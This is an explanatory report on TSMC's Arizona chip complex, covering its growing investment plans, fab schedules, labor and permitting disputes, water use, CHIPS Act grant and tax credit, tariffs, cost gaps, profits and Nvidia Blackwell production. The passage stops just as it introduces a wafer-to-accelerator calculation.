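# TSMC Arizona: CHIPS Act subsidy and advanced chip production in the United States

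## What is TSMC Arizona, and how has it been built?

TSMC Arizona is the American manufacturing subsidiary of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and runs a complex of chip factories on the northern edge of Phoenix. TSMC makes over 90% of the world's leading-edge logic chips, the processors that do the computing in phones, servers and AI systems. Until late 2024, it made all of its most advanced chips in Taiwan. The Phoenix site now has one factory in production, a second receiving its machinery, and more under construction or planned. The project's planned cost has risen from $12 billion, when TSMC announced it in May 2020, to $265 billion.

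### Chipmaking in brief

TSMC is a foundry, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design. Nvidia, Apple and AMD sell processors but own no factories that could make them. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its *Business Report* (2026).

A chip factory, or fab, starts with wafers, which are discs of silicon 12 inches across. Over several months, it puts each wafer through hundreds of steps that lay down material, print patterns with light and etch away the excess. The finished wafer holds a grid of dies, each one a chip. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. Yield strongly affects the cost of each working chip, because processing a wafer costs about the same whether 50% or 90% of its dies work.

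A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's nodes run from N5 and N4 (the "5-nanometer" family) through N3 and N2 to A16 and A14, the newest. The numbers in these names no longer measure any particular part of the chip. A new node lets chips run faster or use less power. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said that A14 would run 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, and fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area. He also said that developing such a node, building the capacity and ramping up production now takes five to seven years.

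A finished die must be packaged, meaning mounted and connected, before it can go into a machine. This is routine for most chips, but AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, need advanced packaging, which joins several dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one component. Advanced packaging happens in a separate plant from the fab, often in a different country.

### Why Arizona, and what TSMC first promised

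By 2020 American companies designed most of the leading processors, but no factory in the United States could match TSMC's newest manufacturing process. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that the American share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%. They also estimated that in 2019 Taiwan held 92% of the capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometers, with South Korea holding the rest. Intel, the one American manufacturer still competing to make the most advanced chips, was years late with its 10-nanometer process. American weapons and data centers relied on chips from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The first Trump administration pressed TSMC to build in the United States.

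TSMC announced on May 15, 2020, that it would build one fab in Arizona for N5 chips, with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Construction would start in 2021 and production in 2024, and the company would spend about $12 billion between 2021 and 2029.

The plant as first planned was small by TSMC's standards. Its 20,000 wafers a month would have come to 240,000 a year, less than 2% of the 15.0 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers TSMC shipped in 2025, though that total includes many older and cheaper chips. N5 had just entered mass production in Taiwan in 2020 and would be four years old when the Phoenix fab opened.

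### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC announced the first increase in its planned investment on December 6, 2022, at a ceremony in Phoenix that President Biden attended. It added a second fab to make N3 chips from 2026, upgraded the first fab from N5 to N4, and raised the total to $40 billion. In April 2024, TSMC added a third fab and raised the total to $65 billion, on the day the Commerce Department announced a preliminary CHIPS Act award of up to $6.6 billion. In March 2025, at the White House with President Trump, TSMC added $100 billion for three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research center, bringing the total to $165 billion.

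The latest increase came on the July 2026 earnings call, when Wei announced another $100 billion for "several more" logic fabs at N2 and below, along with packaging plants. When an analyst asked how many, Wei said there would probably be four or more and agreed that this number included both packaging plants and wafer fabs, but he did not commit to a split between them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* gives a total of 12 facilities. *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026), from the Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's development agency, divides the 12 into ten fabs and two packaging plants, and describes all four new buildings as fabs for 2-nanometer or more advanced chips.

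A second dispute over figures began on December 4, 2026, when TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab with Trump present. According to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), Wei told the audience that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. A TSMC spokesperson then told Reuters that Wei had meant the $100 billion from July and that the official figure "remains US$265 billion". When asked about the difference, a White House official stood by $365 billion, and the White House repeated that figure in a press release the next day, as EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) reported.

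TSMC's figure of $265 billion is the one to use. The total in the Commerce Department's own July release is the same, made up of the original $65 billion, $100 billion from March 2025 and $100 billion from July 2026. Reaching $365 billion would take a further commitment since then, which TSMC denies making. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*, quotes Wei joking at the ceremony that he has to add $100 billion every time he meets supporters.

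All of these totals are plans, and they far exceed actual spending. On its earnings calls, TSMC reports capital spending for the whole company and doesn't list Arizona separately. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Wendell Huang put company-wide capital spending over the previous five years at $167 billion. The $265 billion Arizona plan is more than one and a half times that. TSMC's 2026 budget is a record $60 billion to $64 billion. Even if the company spent that much every year on Arizona alone, the plan would take more than four years, and TSMC intends to build 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the same period.

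When the analyst on the July call asked for a timetable, Wei said that "the schedule will depend on the market situation". So the $265 billion is a statement of intent with no end date, and a slump in demand for AI chips could slow the spending or reduce it. TSMC calls the project the largest foreign direct investment in a greenfield site in American history, but that claim refers to the planned investment.

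Arizona may not get all of TSMC's future American investment. On the October 2026 earnings call, Wei said the company had sent a team to assess sites in Texas, 张's *台积电法说会* reported. By late November, TSMC was considering a $22 billion plant there, according to Mencinger's *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*.

### The fabs and their dates

TSMC Arizona's first fab began high-volume production on or close to its original schedule, though people often describe the project as years late. In 2020, TSMC said production would start in 2024. It began building in 2021, and in July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told investors that production would slip to 2025. Most stories about the project failing date from the following months. But the fab entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, on a slightly newer node than TSMC had promised. Rick Cassidy,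 then chairman of TSMC Arizona, told CNBC in December 2024 that the plant was almost back on its original schedule. The Arizona Commerce Authority describes yields as comparable to those in Taiwan, and TSMC describes them as good, but neither gives a figure.

In December 2022 TSMC promised N3 production at the second fab in 2026. In January 2024 Liu pushed that back to 2027 or 2028, and the April 2024 plan set the date at 2028. In January 2026 TSMC moved it up to the second half of 2027, and Focus Taiwan reported that American clients had urged the company to speed up. By October the target was the third quarter of 2027, according to 张. That is about a year later than the 2022 promise but some months earlier than the April 2024 plan.

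Demand and subsidies probably explain at least as much of the second fab's schedule, including that delay, as labor does. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the building was complete by January 2026 but the machinery was not due until the fourth quarter. Fitting out a cleanroom accounts for part of that gap. But Liu had said in January 2024 that the choice of technology for the fab would depend on customers and on how much the US government offered in incentives, and the later acceleration followed a surge in orders for AI chips.

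Sources give conflicting dates for the third fab. TSMC says construction began in 2025, while the news agency ANI put the start in 2026. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that equipment would be installed in the third fab later that year, but in the company's transcript the 2026 installation is for the second fab, and Chen gives September 2027 for the third. If the third fab then takes about as long as the second to go from first equipment to production, it would start production in the second half of 2028, ahead of the "end of the decade" that TSMC promised in 2024. This is only a rough inference, since N2 would be new to the site.

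| Fab | Node | First date given for production | Revised dates | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N4 (N5 in the 2020 plan) | 2024 | 2025 (July 2023) | In volume production since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| 2 | N3 | 2026 | 2027 or 2028 (January 2024); 2028 (April 2024); second half of 2027 (January 2026); third quarter of 2027 (October 2026) | Building complete, machinery going in |
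| 3 | N2 and A16 | By the end of the decade | No firmer public date | Under construction since 2025 |
| 4 | N2 and A16 | No public date | None | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| 5 | Not disclosed by TSMC | No public date | None | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 |
| 6 | Not disclosed | No public date | None | Planned |
| Four or more further plants | N2 and below, plus packaging | No public date | None | Announced in July 2026 |

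At the December ceremony, Trump said that the fifth fab would be the first facility to make 1.4-nanometer chips, which would mean TSMC's A14 node, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC's Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). Phoenix is very unlikely to make A14 chips first, though it may well make them one day. TSMC has scheduled volume production of A14 for 2028. The first Arizona fab took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction to volume output, and at that pace the fifth would open around mid-2030. Wei also said on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company ramps up its newest node in Taiwan because a new node needs close contact with the research teams there.

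TSMC has roughly doubled the size of the site to make room for the expansion. In January 2026, it completed the purchase of the South Campus, which covers about 900 acres near the original 1,100-acre site.

### Installers, permits and the union dispute

Liu attributed the 2023 postponement to a shortage of people who knew how to install equipment in a semiconductor-grade building, although Phoenix had plenty of construction workers. The pipes in such a building carry ultrapure water and hazardous gases, and a small mistake can contaminate the product. TSMC said it would fly in experienced technicians from Taiwan for a limited time to do the work and train local crews.

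In the summer of 2023, Arizona Pipe Trades 469, a union of plumbers and pipefitters, started a petition asking members of Congress to block visas for about 500 Taiwanese workers. The union argued that TSMC was blaming American workers for its own poor planning as a pretext for bringing in cheaper labor. TSMC replied that the visitors had specialist experience, would stay only briefly and would not replace anyone. Both sides had a point, because the skills were scarce in Arizona but local workers could learn the jobs. In December 2023, TSMC and the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council settled the dispute with an agreement that gave priority to local hiring, committed the company to training and to more openness about site safety, and still allowed for foreign specialists.

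Wei told an audience at National Taiwan University in January 2025 that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that permitting took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. He said TSMC had to help write rules where no local ones existed for a plant of this kind, which resulted in 18,000 rules and cost $35 million. In January 2023, Huang told investors that the buildings could cost four to five times as much as in Taiwan, citing labor, permits, safety codes, inflation and the learning curve. That multiple does not cover the machines inside, which make up most of the price of a fab and cost about the same anywhere.

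Some of these problems have persisted beyond the first fab. Yeh Chun-hsien, who heads Taiwan's National Development Council and represents the Taiwanese government's development fund on TSMC's board, visited the site in spring 2026. According to ANI's *TSMC Arizona project yields profit amid water and labour challenges* (2026), he cited difficulty getting visas for overseas hires, labor shortages, concerns about a steady power supply, and complex state rules on the environment and electricity use. He also said that TSMC had found the first fab's trial run surprisingly smooth.

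### Hours, management and the lawsuit

American and Taiwanese engineers at the fab had different ideas of how an engineer should work. The fullest account comes from the reporter Viola Zhou, who spoke to more than 20 current and former employees for the magazine *Rest of World* in 2024. American engineers described 12-hour days, weekend shifts, strict hierarchy and managers who criticized people in front of colleagues. Taiwanese engineers described Americans who would not stay late when a machine went down, and resented covering for them. TSMC's expectations had a practical basis, because a fab runs day and night and an idle machine is very costly. In June 2023, Liu said that people unwilling to work shifts should not enter the industry. But many of the Americans could find better hours for similar pay elsewhere, and some left.

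The complaints reached court in August 2024, when Deborah Howington, a recruiting executive at TSMC's American arm, sued the company in federal court in California. A dozen more current and former workers joined her that November in a proposed class action. They allege that TSMC favors Taiwanese and other East Asian staff in hiring, assignments and promotion, conducts business in Mandarin that others cannot follow, and pushed Americans out. More plaintiffs joined in 2025, alleging harassment and unsafe conditions. At that time, no court had decided whether the discrimination took place. TSMC says that it hires and promotes without regard to race, nationality or other protected characteristics. The employees' accounts are good evidence that the clash was real and widespread, but weaker evidence of unlawful discrimination. To lower-ranking staff, a Taiwanese company that keeps its most experienced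 people in senior posts can look much like one that prefers Taiwanese people for their origin.

TSMC's longer-term answer is to train more people locally. Early on, it sent several hundred American engineers to Taiwan, many for a year or more, to learn in a working fab. It now offers technicians free training and does not require them to have a college degree. It opened a registered apprenticeship in 2024, and Maricopa County's community colleges teach a two-week introductory course.

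Liu retired as chairman in June 2024, and Wei, already chief executive, took over the role. Rose Castanares succeeded Brian Harrison as president of the Arizona subsidiary around the start of 2025.

### Water, jobs and taxes

Fabs rinse wafers repeatedly with very pure water, and Phoenix is in a desert. The first fab needs about 4.7 million gallons a day, according to figures TSMC gave CNBC in late 2024, and the company recycles around 65% of its water. TSMC is building a reclamation plant, due in 2028, that should raise this to 90% or more, cutting each fab's fresh water intake by more than two-thirds. But the campus is growing fast enough to outweigh that saving. If ten fabs each used as much water as the first, they would together draw nearly three times as much fresh water at 90% recycling as one fab draws at 65%. After returning from Arizona, Yeh described water as a major concern for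 the company, which hopes for help from the state.

The most detailed economic forecast comes from the Greater Phoenix Economic Council, which recruits employers to the region and so has reason to be optimistic. Its April 2024 analysis covers only the $65 billion plan for the first three fabs. According to TSMC, the council expected $1.4 billion in tax revenue for Arizona over 13 years, or a little over $100 million a year, along with $9.3 billion in personal income and $32.9 billion in economic output. Nearly half of that output would come indirectly, through suppliers and local spending.

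Job forecasts vary far more. TSMC Arizona employed more than 3,500 people in July 2026, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority, and TSMC expects the first three fabs to create 6,000 direct jobs. For the whole campus, TSMC's chairman, Wei, forecast 18,000 new jobs at TSMC, 20,000 indirect jobs and 40,000 construction jobs, Reuters reported from the December groundbreaking. The White House forecasts more than 100,000 direct jobs, according to EconoTimes. Even if 40,000 of those were construction jobs, the rest would be more than three times the 18,000 that Wei expects at TSMC.

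## What public support does the project get, and does it make money?

The best-known public support for TSMC Arizona is a federal grant of up to $6.6 billion, but a tax credit is probably worth several times as much. US tariff policy gives TSMC another reason to build in the country. The subsidiary has made a profit since 2025, although that profit depends partly on prices TSMC sets for itself.

### The CHIPS Act award

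The Commerce Department completed the award in November 2024. It was the first major contract under the $52.7 billion CHIPS program and came weeks before Donald Trump, who had criticized the program, returned to office (Shepardson, 2024, *US finalizes $6.6 billion chips award for TSMC ahead of Trump return*).

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with TSMC Arizona* lists up to $5 billion in loans in addition to the grant, both for the first three fabs. The department pays the grant in stages, as TSMC completes construction, production and commercial milestones, and it lends against money that TSMC has already invested. TSMC may never need the loans, since it held NT$2.77 trillion (about $88 billion) in cash at the end of 2025. The long-term bank loans in its accounts were all in Taiwanese dollars or yen, which suggests that it had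 not borrowed from the U.S. government by then.

TSMC has promised not to buy back stock for five years, subject to some exceptions, according to the government's award page for TSMC Arizona. Such limits are meant to keep subsidized companies from handing spare cash to shareholders instead of building. The promise barely restricts TSMC, which paid NT$467 billion in dividends in 2025 and bought back no shares, according to its accounts for the year.

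TSMC also agreed to share excess profits with the government. Under the program's 2023 funding notice, a recipient pays back part of its returns if they exceed its own projections by an agreed margin, up to 75% of the grant. TSMC would owe at most about $5 billion. The projections are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the recent profits are near the threshold.

Under the CHIPS Act's national security guardrails, a recipient may not materially expand its chipmaking capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. Commerce's rules limit expansion to 5% at existing advanced plants and 10% at existing plants that make older chips. They also restrict joint research and technology licensing with entities of concern, and a recipient that breaks the rules can lose the whole award. The restrictions constrain TSMC, whose fab in Nanjing earned NT$15.0 billion in the first half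 of 2026.

### How much has TSMC received?

Huang, the chief financial officer, told CNBC in January 2025 that TSMC had received $1.5 billion from the CHIPS program in the previous quarter. Later payments are harder to trace because TSMC publishes one total for its subsidies from the United States, Japan, Germany and China. That total was NT$75.2 billion in 2024 and NT$76.3 billion in 2025, or $4.82 billion over the two years, according to Taiwan News.

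Arizona's share through 2025 is therefore between $1.5 billion and $4.8 billion, and probably well below the top of that range, since Japan was subsidizing the Kumamoto plant over the same period. Even an exact figure for Arizona might not show how much of the $6.6 billion remained, because TSMC also describes the tax credit as an "investment grant" in its accounts. TSMC also recorded NT$1.6 billion of interest income on government grants receivable, so it had earned some support that it hadn't yet collected.

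The payments arrive unevenly. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC received NT$505 million from the United States, Japan and Germany, 98.56% less than a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto unit fab swings to profit in Q1*.

Local government has helped as well. Phoenix agreed in 2020 to spend about $205 million on roads, water lines and sewers for the site.

### The investment tax credit

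The CHIPS Act also created a tax credit worth a percentage of what a company spends on a chip plant. TSMC intended from the start to claim it. The preliminary terms that NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the CHIPS program, published in April 2024 mention a credit of up to 25%. In July 2025, Trump's tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, raised the rate to 35% for property that enters service after December 31, 2025. A company can take the credit as a cash payment, so it benefits even a subsidiary that owes little American tax.

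To qualify for the tax credit, property must be new, depreciable and integral to a plant whose main purpose is making chips or chipmaking equipment. Buildings and machinery qualify, and packaging plants can too, but land and office space do not. Most of the first fab entered service before 2026, so that portion should receive a 25% credit. The machinery now being installed in the second fab should receive 35%.

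The grant is about 10% of the $65 billion plan it was meant to support, and only 2.5% of the $265 billion TSMC now plans to spend. The credit grows with spending. A reasonable guess, given how much of a fab's cost is machinery, is that 80% of the money goes to qualifying property. On $65 billion, the credit would then be worth $13 billion at the old rate and $18 billion at the new rate of 35%, or two to three times the grant. On $265 billion, it would be worth $74 billion at the new rate, more than 11 times the grant.

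The last figure is a maximum that TSMC is unlikely to reach, because the credit covers only property whose construction begins by December 31, 2026. To meet that deadline, a company must start significant physical work or spend 5% of the cost, and then continue the work. Clearing a site or holding a ceremony does not count. The first three fabs should easily qualify. The fourth and fifth may qualify, depending on how far the work has gone by the deadline. The sixth and the plants that TSMC announced in July have no public start date. They could miss the credit unless Congress extends the deadline or enough work on them has already begun.

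TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab 27 days before the deadline. SETN's *台積電亞利桑那廠12/4辦擴建典禮 2奈米考慮落腳德州*, a Taiwanese broadcaster's preview of the event, ties the groundbreaking to the opening of the South Campus and to demand from Nvidia and other AI customers. With this much money at stake, TSMC surely knew the date, but the link between the deadline and the groundbreaking is an inference from timing.

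### Tariffs and the January 2026 agreement

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. Trump used it in January 2026 to put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. The tariff is narrow, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). It covers only logic chips within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, and it exempts seven uses, including research, startups, consumer electronics and, most importantly, American data centers.

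The data center exemption covers nearly everything the AI industry buys. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost entirely free of the tariff in the first half of 2026. A 25% duty on all of them would have been about $36 billion.

It is unclear whether the exemption will last. A Commerce Department review of it was due on July 1 but remained unpublished in late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members would pay more without the exemption, estimates that removing it would cost the economy $90 billion a year. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming but that companies committing to American manufacturing would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs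 Coming, With Carveouts*.

Taiwan had already negotiated relief of this kind in an agreement of January 2026. A Taiwanese company building chip plants in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during the approved construction period. Once the plants are finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times their capacity. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could thus import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. These terms reward TSMC for planning more American capacity and for continuing to build.

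The agreement also capped the general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. The reciprocal tariffs have since lost their legal basis, and in July Washington replaced them with duties under a different trade law, at 10% for Taiwan, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026). Section 232 is a separate power and remains in force. When the US Trade Representative set out further tariffs over industrial overcapacity in November, it left out chips because Section 232 already covers them, according to 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*. The import allowances therefore still matter, mainly as protection against a broader tariff that officials have threatened but not yet imposed.

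### Subsidy, tariffs or demand?

In the same press release, the U.S. Commerce Department and TSMC give different reasons for the latest $100 billion investment. The department presents it as a result of the January trade agreement. TSMC's Wei thanks the administration but attributes the investment to "strong multi-year demand from our leading U.S. customers."

The grant can't explain an expansion of this size. It equals about six weeks of TSMC's 2025 profit, and the plan has grown by $200 billion since the award with no announced increase in the grant. Subsidy mattered earlier, when the project was small and its economics looked poor. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary who negotiated the award, told Shepardson that officials had to persuade TSMC to expand and American companies to buy the chips. The larger tax credit more likely explains the later growth, particularly the speed of construction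 starts in 2026.

Demand best explains how much capacity TSMC is adding. Customers headquartered in the United States provided 74% of its revenue in 2025, and they want more AI chips than it can make. But TSMC could meet that demand from Taiwan, where it is also building and where costs are lower. The threat of tariffs is probably a major reason so much of the new capacity is going to Arizona, along with customers' worries about relying on one island.

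Tariffs may deserve less weight. Morningstar analysts doubted that they would hinder TSMC, given its dominance, according to Associated Press' *Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC sees nearly 40% jump in its net profit* (2025). If Nvidia has no alternative supplier, TSMC can pass the tariff on. But Nvidia and Apple would then be paying it, so they would have a strong reason to ask TSMC for American wafers. A slump in AI spending would help show whether tariffs or demand matter more. If demand is the main reason for TSMC's expansion in Arizona, the company will slow down there whatever the tariff rate.

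### How much more do Arizona chips cost?

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder and longtime head, said in an April 2022 Brookings Institution podcast that making chips in the United States costs 50% more than in Taiwan. He based this on 25 years of experience with a TSMC plant in Washington state. That plant makes older chips, for which labor and running costs matter more than for leading-edge chips.

Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure other things:

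- The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2020 that a new American fab costs about 30% more than one in Taiwan to build and run over ten years. They attributed 40 to 70% of the American disadvantage to the incentives that other governments offer, so larger US subsidies directly shrink the gap.
- TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona costs TSMC less than 10% more than in Taiwan. Equipment, with its similar price everywhere, accounts for more than two-thirds of the cost of a wafer, and labor for less than 2%.
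- Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company more than 5% but less than 20% extra. This is a price, so it includes whatever profit TSMC chooses to take.

TSMC's guidance suggests that the 10% estimate may be too low, at least for now. In July 2026 Huang said that overseas fabs would take 2 to 3 percentage points off the company's gross margin at first and 3 to 4 points later, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, and TSMC's was 60% in 2025. If overseas fabs supplied a tenth of revenue, a company-wide loss of 2 points would put the margin at those fabs 20 points lower, at 40%. At equal prices, their costs would be 50% higher than at home, which matches Chang's number. This calculation makes a gap of a few percent hard to believe, but it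 can't settle the matter, because the one-tenth share is an assumption and the guidance includes startup costs and fabs in other countries.

TSMC can recover some of the extra cost from customers. Wei said in October 2026 that its prices depend on where the chips are made and which technology they use, according to SETN's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

### Chang's wider doubts

In the same podcast, Chang also called the American effort to bring back chipmaking an expensive exercise in futility. He argued that the country lacked manufacturing talent, that subsidies would raise output only somewhat, and that the resulting chips would be too expensive to compete in world markets. At the Phoenix ceremony in December 2022, he said that globalization and free trade were almost dead.

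Raimondo replied in her interview with Shepardson that "the market does not price in national security." On this view, the country pays more for a supply that doesn't cross the Taiwan Strait, and calling the chips uncompetitive misses the project's purpose. Chang's answer to this argument was that if there were a war over Taiwan, the United States would have much more than chips to worry about.

He was too pessimistic about the factory itself. Its yields are reportedly as good as Taiwan's, and by mid-2025 Apple, AMD and others had booked all of the first fab's capacity, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Delivers 2Q25 Investment Income; as Kumamoto Fab Struggles with Losses* (2025). His claim about costs has proved more accurate. High profits don't refute it, because a company with a 60% gross margin can still make money when its production costs rise by 50%.

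### What the accounts show

TSMC Arizona lost about NT$14.3 billion in 2024, when it was paying for a fab that had barely begun to sell chips. In 2025 it made a profit of NT$16.1 billion, or a little over $500 million, including NT$11.4 billion in the fourth quarter. It made NT$18.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and NT$17.3 billion in the second.

TSMC Arizona made a profit of about $1.1 billion in the first half of 2026, making it TSMC's most profitable overseas site but only 2.4% of the group's net profit, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Overseas Plants in US and Japan Report H1 Profits*. The subsidiary had lost roughly NT$39 billion between 2021 and 2024, and its cumulative earnings since 2021 turned positive only in the second quarter of 2026.

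TSMC Arizona's profit fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). Investors blamed the cost of expansion. The journalist Tim Culpan reported another likely cause, a power failure at a gas supplier in September that stopped production and ruined wafers.

The Arizona subsidiary's profit depends on the price its parent, TSMC, pays for its output, as well as on efficiency. TSMC bought NT$67.1 billion of output from Arizona in 2025 and sells to the final customers itself. If those purchases were nearly all of the subsidiary's revenue, its profit was about 24% of sales, against 45% for the group. A higher internal price would move profit from Taiwan to Arizona without changing what the group earns. The purchases also look low for a busy fab. TrendForce puts the first fab's capacity at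 about 30,000 wafers a month. A full year at that rate would imply a price of less than $6,000 a wafer, far below the $15,000 or more that analysts usually estimate for wafers of this generation. Either the fab made much less than its capacity in 2025, or TSMC pays it well under the market price.

Depreciation will also reduce profits. TSMC spreads the cost of its machines over about five years, starting when they are ready for use. The second fab's equipment will therefore add to expenses from around 2027, before the fab reaches full output. The current accounts look better than they otherwise would because they combine a busy first fab with later fabs that use a lot of cash but do not yet add much depreciation.

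Subsidies also affect profit through depreciation. TSMC deducts grants for equipment from the equipment's recorded cost, which lowers depreciation in later years. With a 35% credit, $10 billion of machines would be recorded at $6.5 billion, and yearly depreciation would fall from $2 billion to $1.3 billion. Profit could therefore reach a record in the first quarter of 2026 while new subsidy payments nearly stopped, because earlier subsidies were still lowering costs.

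### How other subsidized fabs compare

The table shows the grants at the time of the final awards, along with the investment they supported then.

| Project | Grant | Planned investment | Grant as a share | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first three fabs | Up to $6.6 billion | $65 billion | 10% | NT$36.1 billion profit, first half of 2026 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | Up to ¥476 billion | $8.6 billion | About 40% | NT$1.7 billion profit, first half of 2026 |
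| TSMC Dresden | €5 billion | Over €10 billion | About half | NT$278 million loss, first quarter of 2026 (under construction) |
| Intel, four US states | Up to $7.86 billion | About $90 billion | 9% | Not reported separately |
| Samsung, Texas | Up to $4.75 billion | Over $37 billion | 13% | Not reported separately |

The CHIPS Act awards to Intel and Samsung both ended up smaller than their preliminary amounts of $8.5 billion and $6.4 billion. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's unpaid grants into part of a government stake of about 10% in the company, while TSMC kept its award as a grant.

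Kumamoto is good evidence that subsidy alone doesn't make a fab profitable. Japan covered a much larger share of the plant's cost, but it still lost NT$9.8 billion in 2025. The plant makes older chips for cars and industrial equipment, and it ran at about half capacity in the first half of that year, while Arizona had more orders than it could fill. The gap in public support is smaller than the table suggests, because the American tax credit comes on top of the grant. If 80% of spending qualified for the 35% credit, the grant and credit together would cover about 38% of the original $65 billion plan, close to the share Japan offered for Kumamoto.

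## How much AI chip production happens in Arizona?

TSMC makes the processor dies for Nvidia's Blackwell AI accelerators in Phoenix but still sends them to Taiwan, where it packages them with memory. The same fab also makes phone chips for Apple. It can't make dies for the newest accelerators, which need a more advanced process. By a rough estimate, Phoenix has a tenth of TSMC's capacity for the N5 and N4 generation and none for anything newer.

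### From design to server

Nvidia, which is based in California, designs the Blackwell GPU. TSMC turns the design into a set of masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print each layer of a chip. TSMC has traditionally made its most advanced masks in Taiwan.

The Phoenix fab then makes the wafers. Peddie's *First made-in-USA Blackwell rolls out* reports that Blackwell has 208 billion transistors and is made on TSMC's 4NP process, a version of N4. That many transistors don't fit on one die, because a lithography machine can print only about 858 square millimeters at a time. Nvidia therefore splits the GPU into two dies, each close to that limit, which work as one processor.

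Next, probes touch every die on the finished wafer to find the ones that work. This has to happen before packaging, since one bad die would waste the good die and the expensive memory packaged with it. Nvidia and TSMC do not appear to have said whether they test Phoenix wafers in Arizona or in Taiwan.

Packaging happens in Taiwan. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026), citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reported in July that GPUs made in Phoenix still had to go there for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method for AI accelerators. TSMC places the GPU's two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board.

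Most of the memory comes from South Korea, where SK Hynix, the leading HBM supplier, and Samsung make theirs. Micron, the third supplier, is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana, due in 2028, to stack and package HBM, but the memory dies would still come from Korea. Micron is building a memory fab in Idaho that should produce its first wafers in 2027. HBM also increasingly depends on TSMC. On TSMC's April 2026 earnings call, Wei listed HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of each memory stack, among the products that need N3.

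The packaged GPU then returns across the Pacific for assembly into a server. Saleem reports that Foxconn has built a factory for GB300 servers in Houston and that Wistron has set up an assembly line in Dallas. Both are Taiwanese companies, and Foxconn also assembles Nvidia servers in Mexico. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) describes a supply chain that starts and ends in the United States but still has crucial packaging steps offshore.

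### What has come out since October 2025

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Phoenix on October 17, 2025, to sign the first Blackwell wafer made in the United States. According to NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*, the wafer showed that Blackwell had reached volume production there. The Arizona Technology Council's *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers* reports that when Huang was asked how many chips Phoenix would make, he answered, "We've ordered in the millions." He did not say over what period. Nvidia has also sometimes counted each of Blackwell's two dies as a GPU, and if Huang did so here, the order would be for half as many accelerators.

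Saleem reported in July 2026 that TSMC had just made some of the first GB300 GPUs in Phoenix, which seems to conflict with volume production nine months earlier. Probably the October wafers were for the original Blackwell chip, and the GB300 uses a later version, Blackwell Ultra. Neither company reports shipments by fab, so it's unclear how many accelerators with Arizona dies have reached customers.

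### From wafers to accelerators

A simple calculation shows roughly how many accelerators a given number of wafers can yield. Its inputs are all assumptions, because Nvidia and TSMC don't publish the actual figures.

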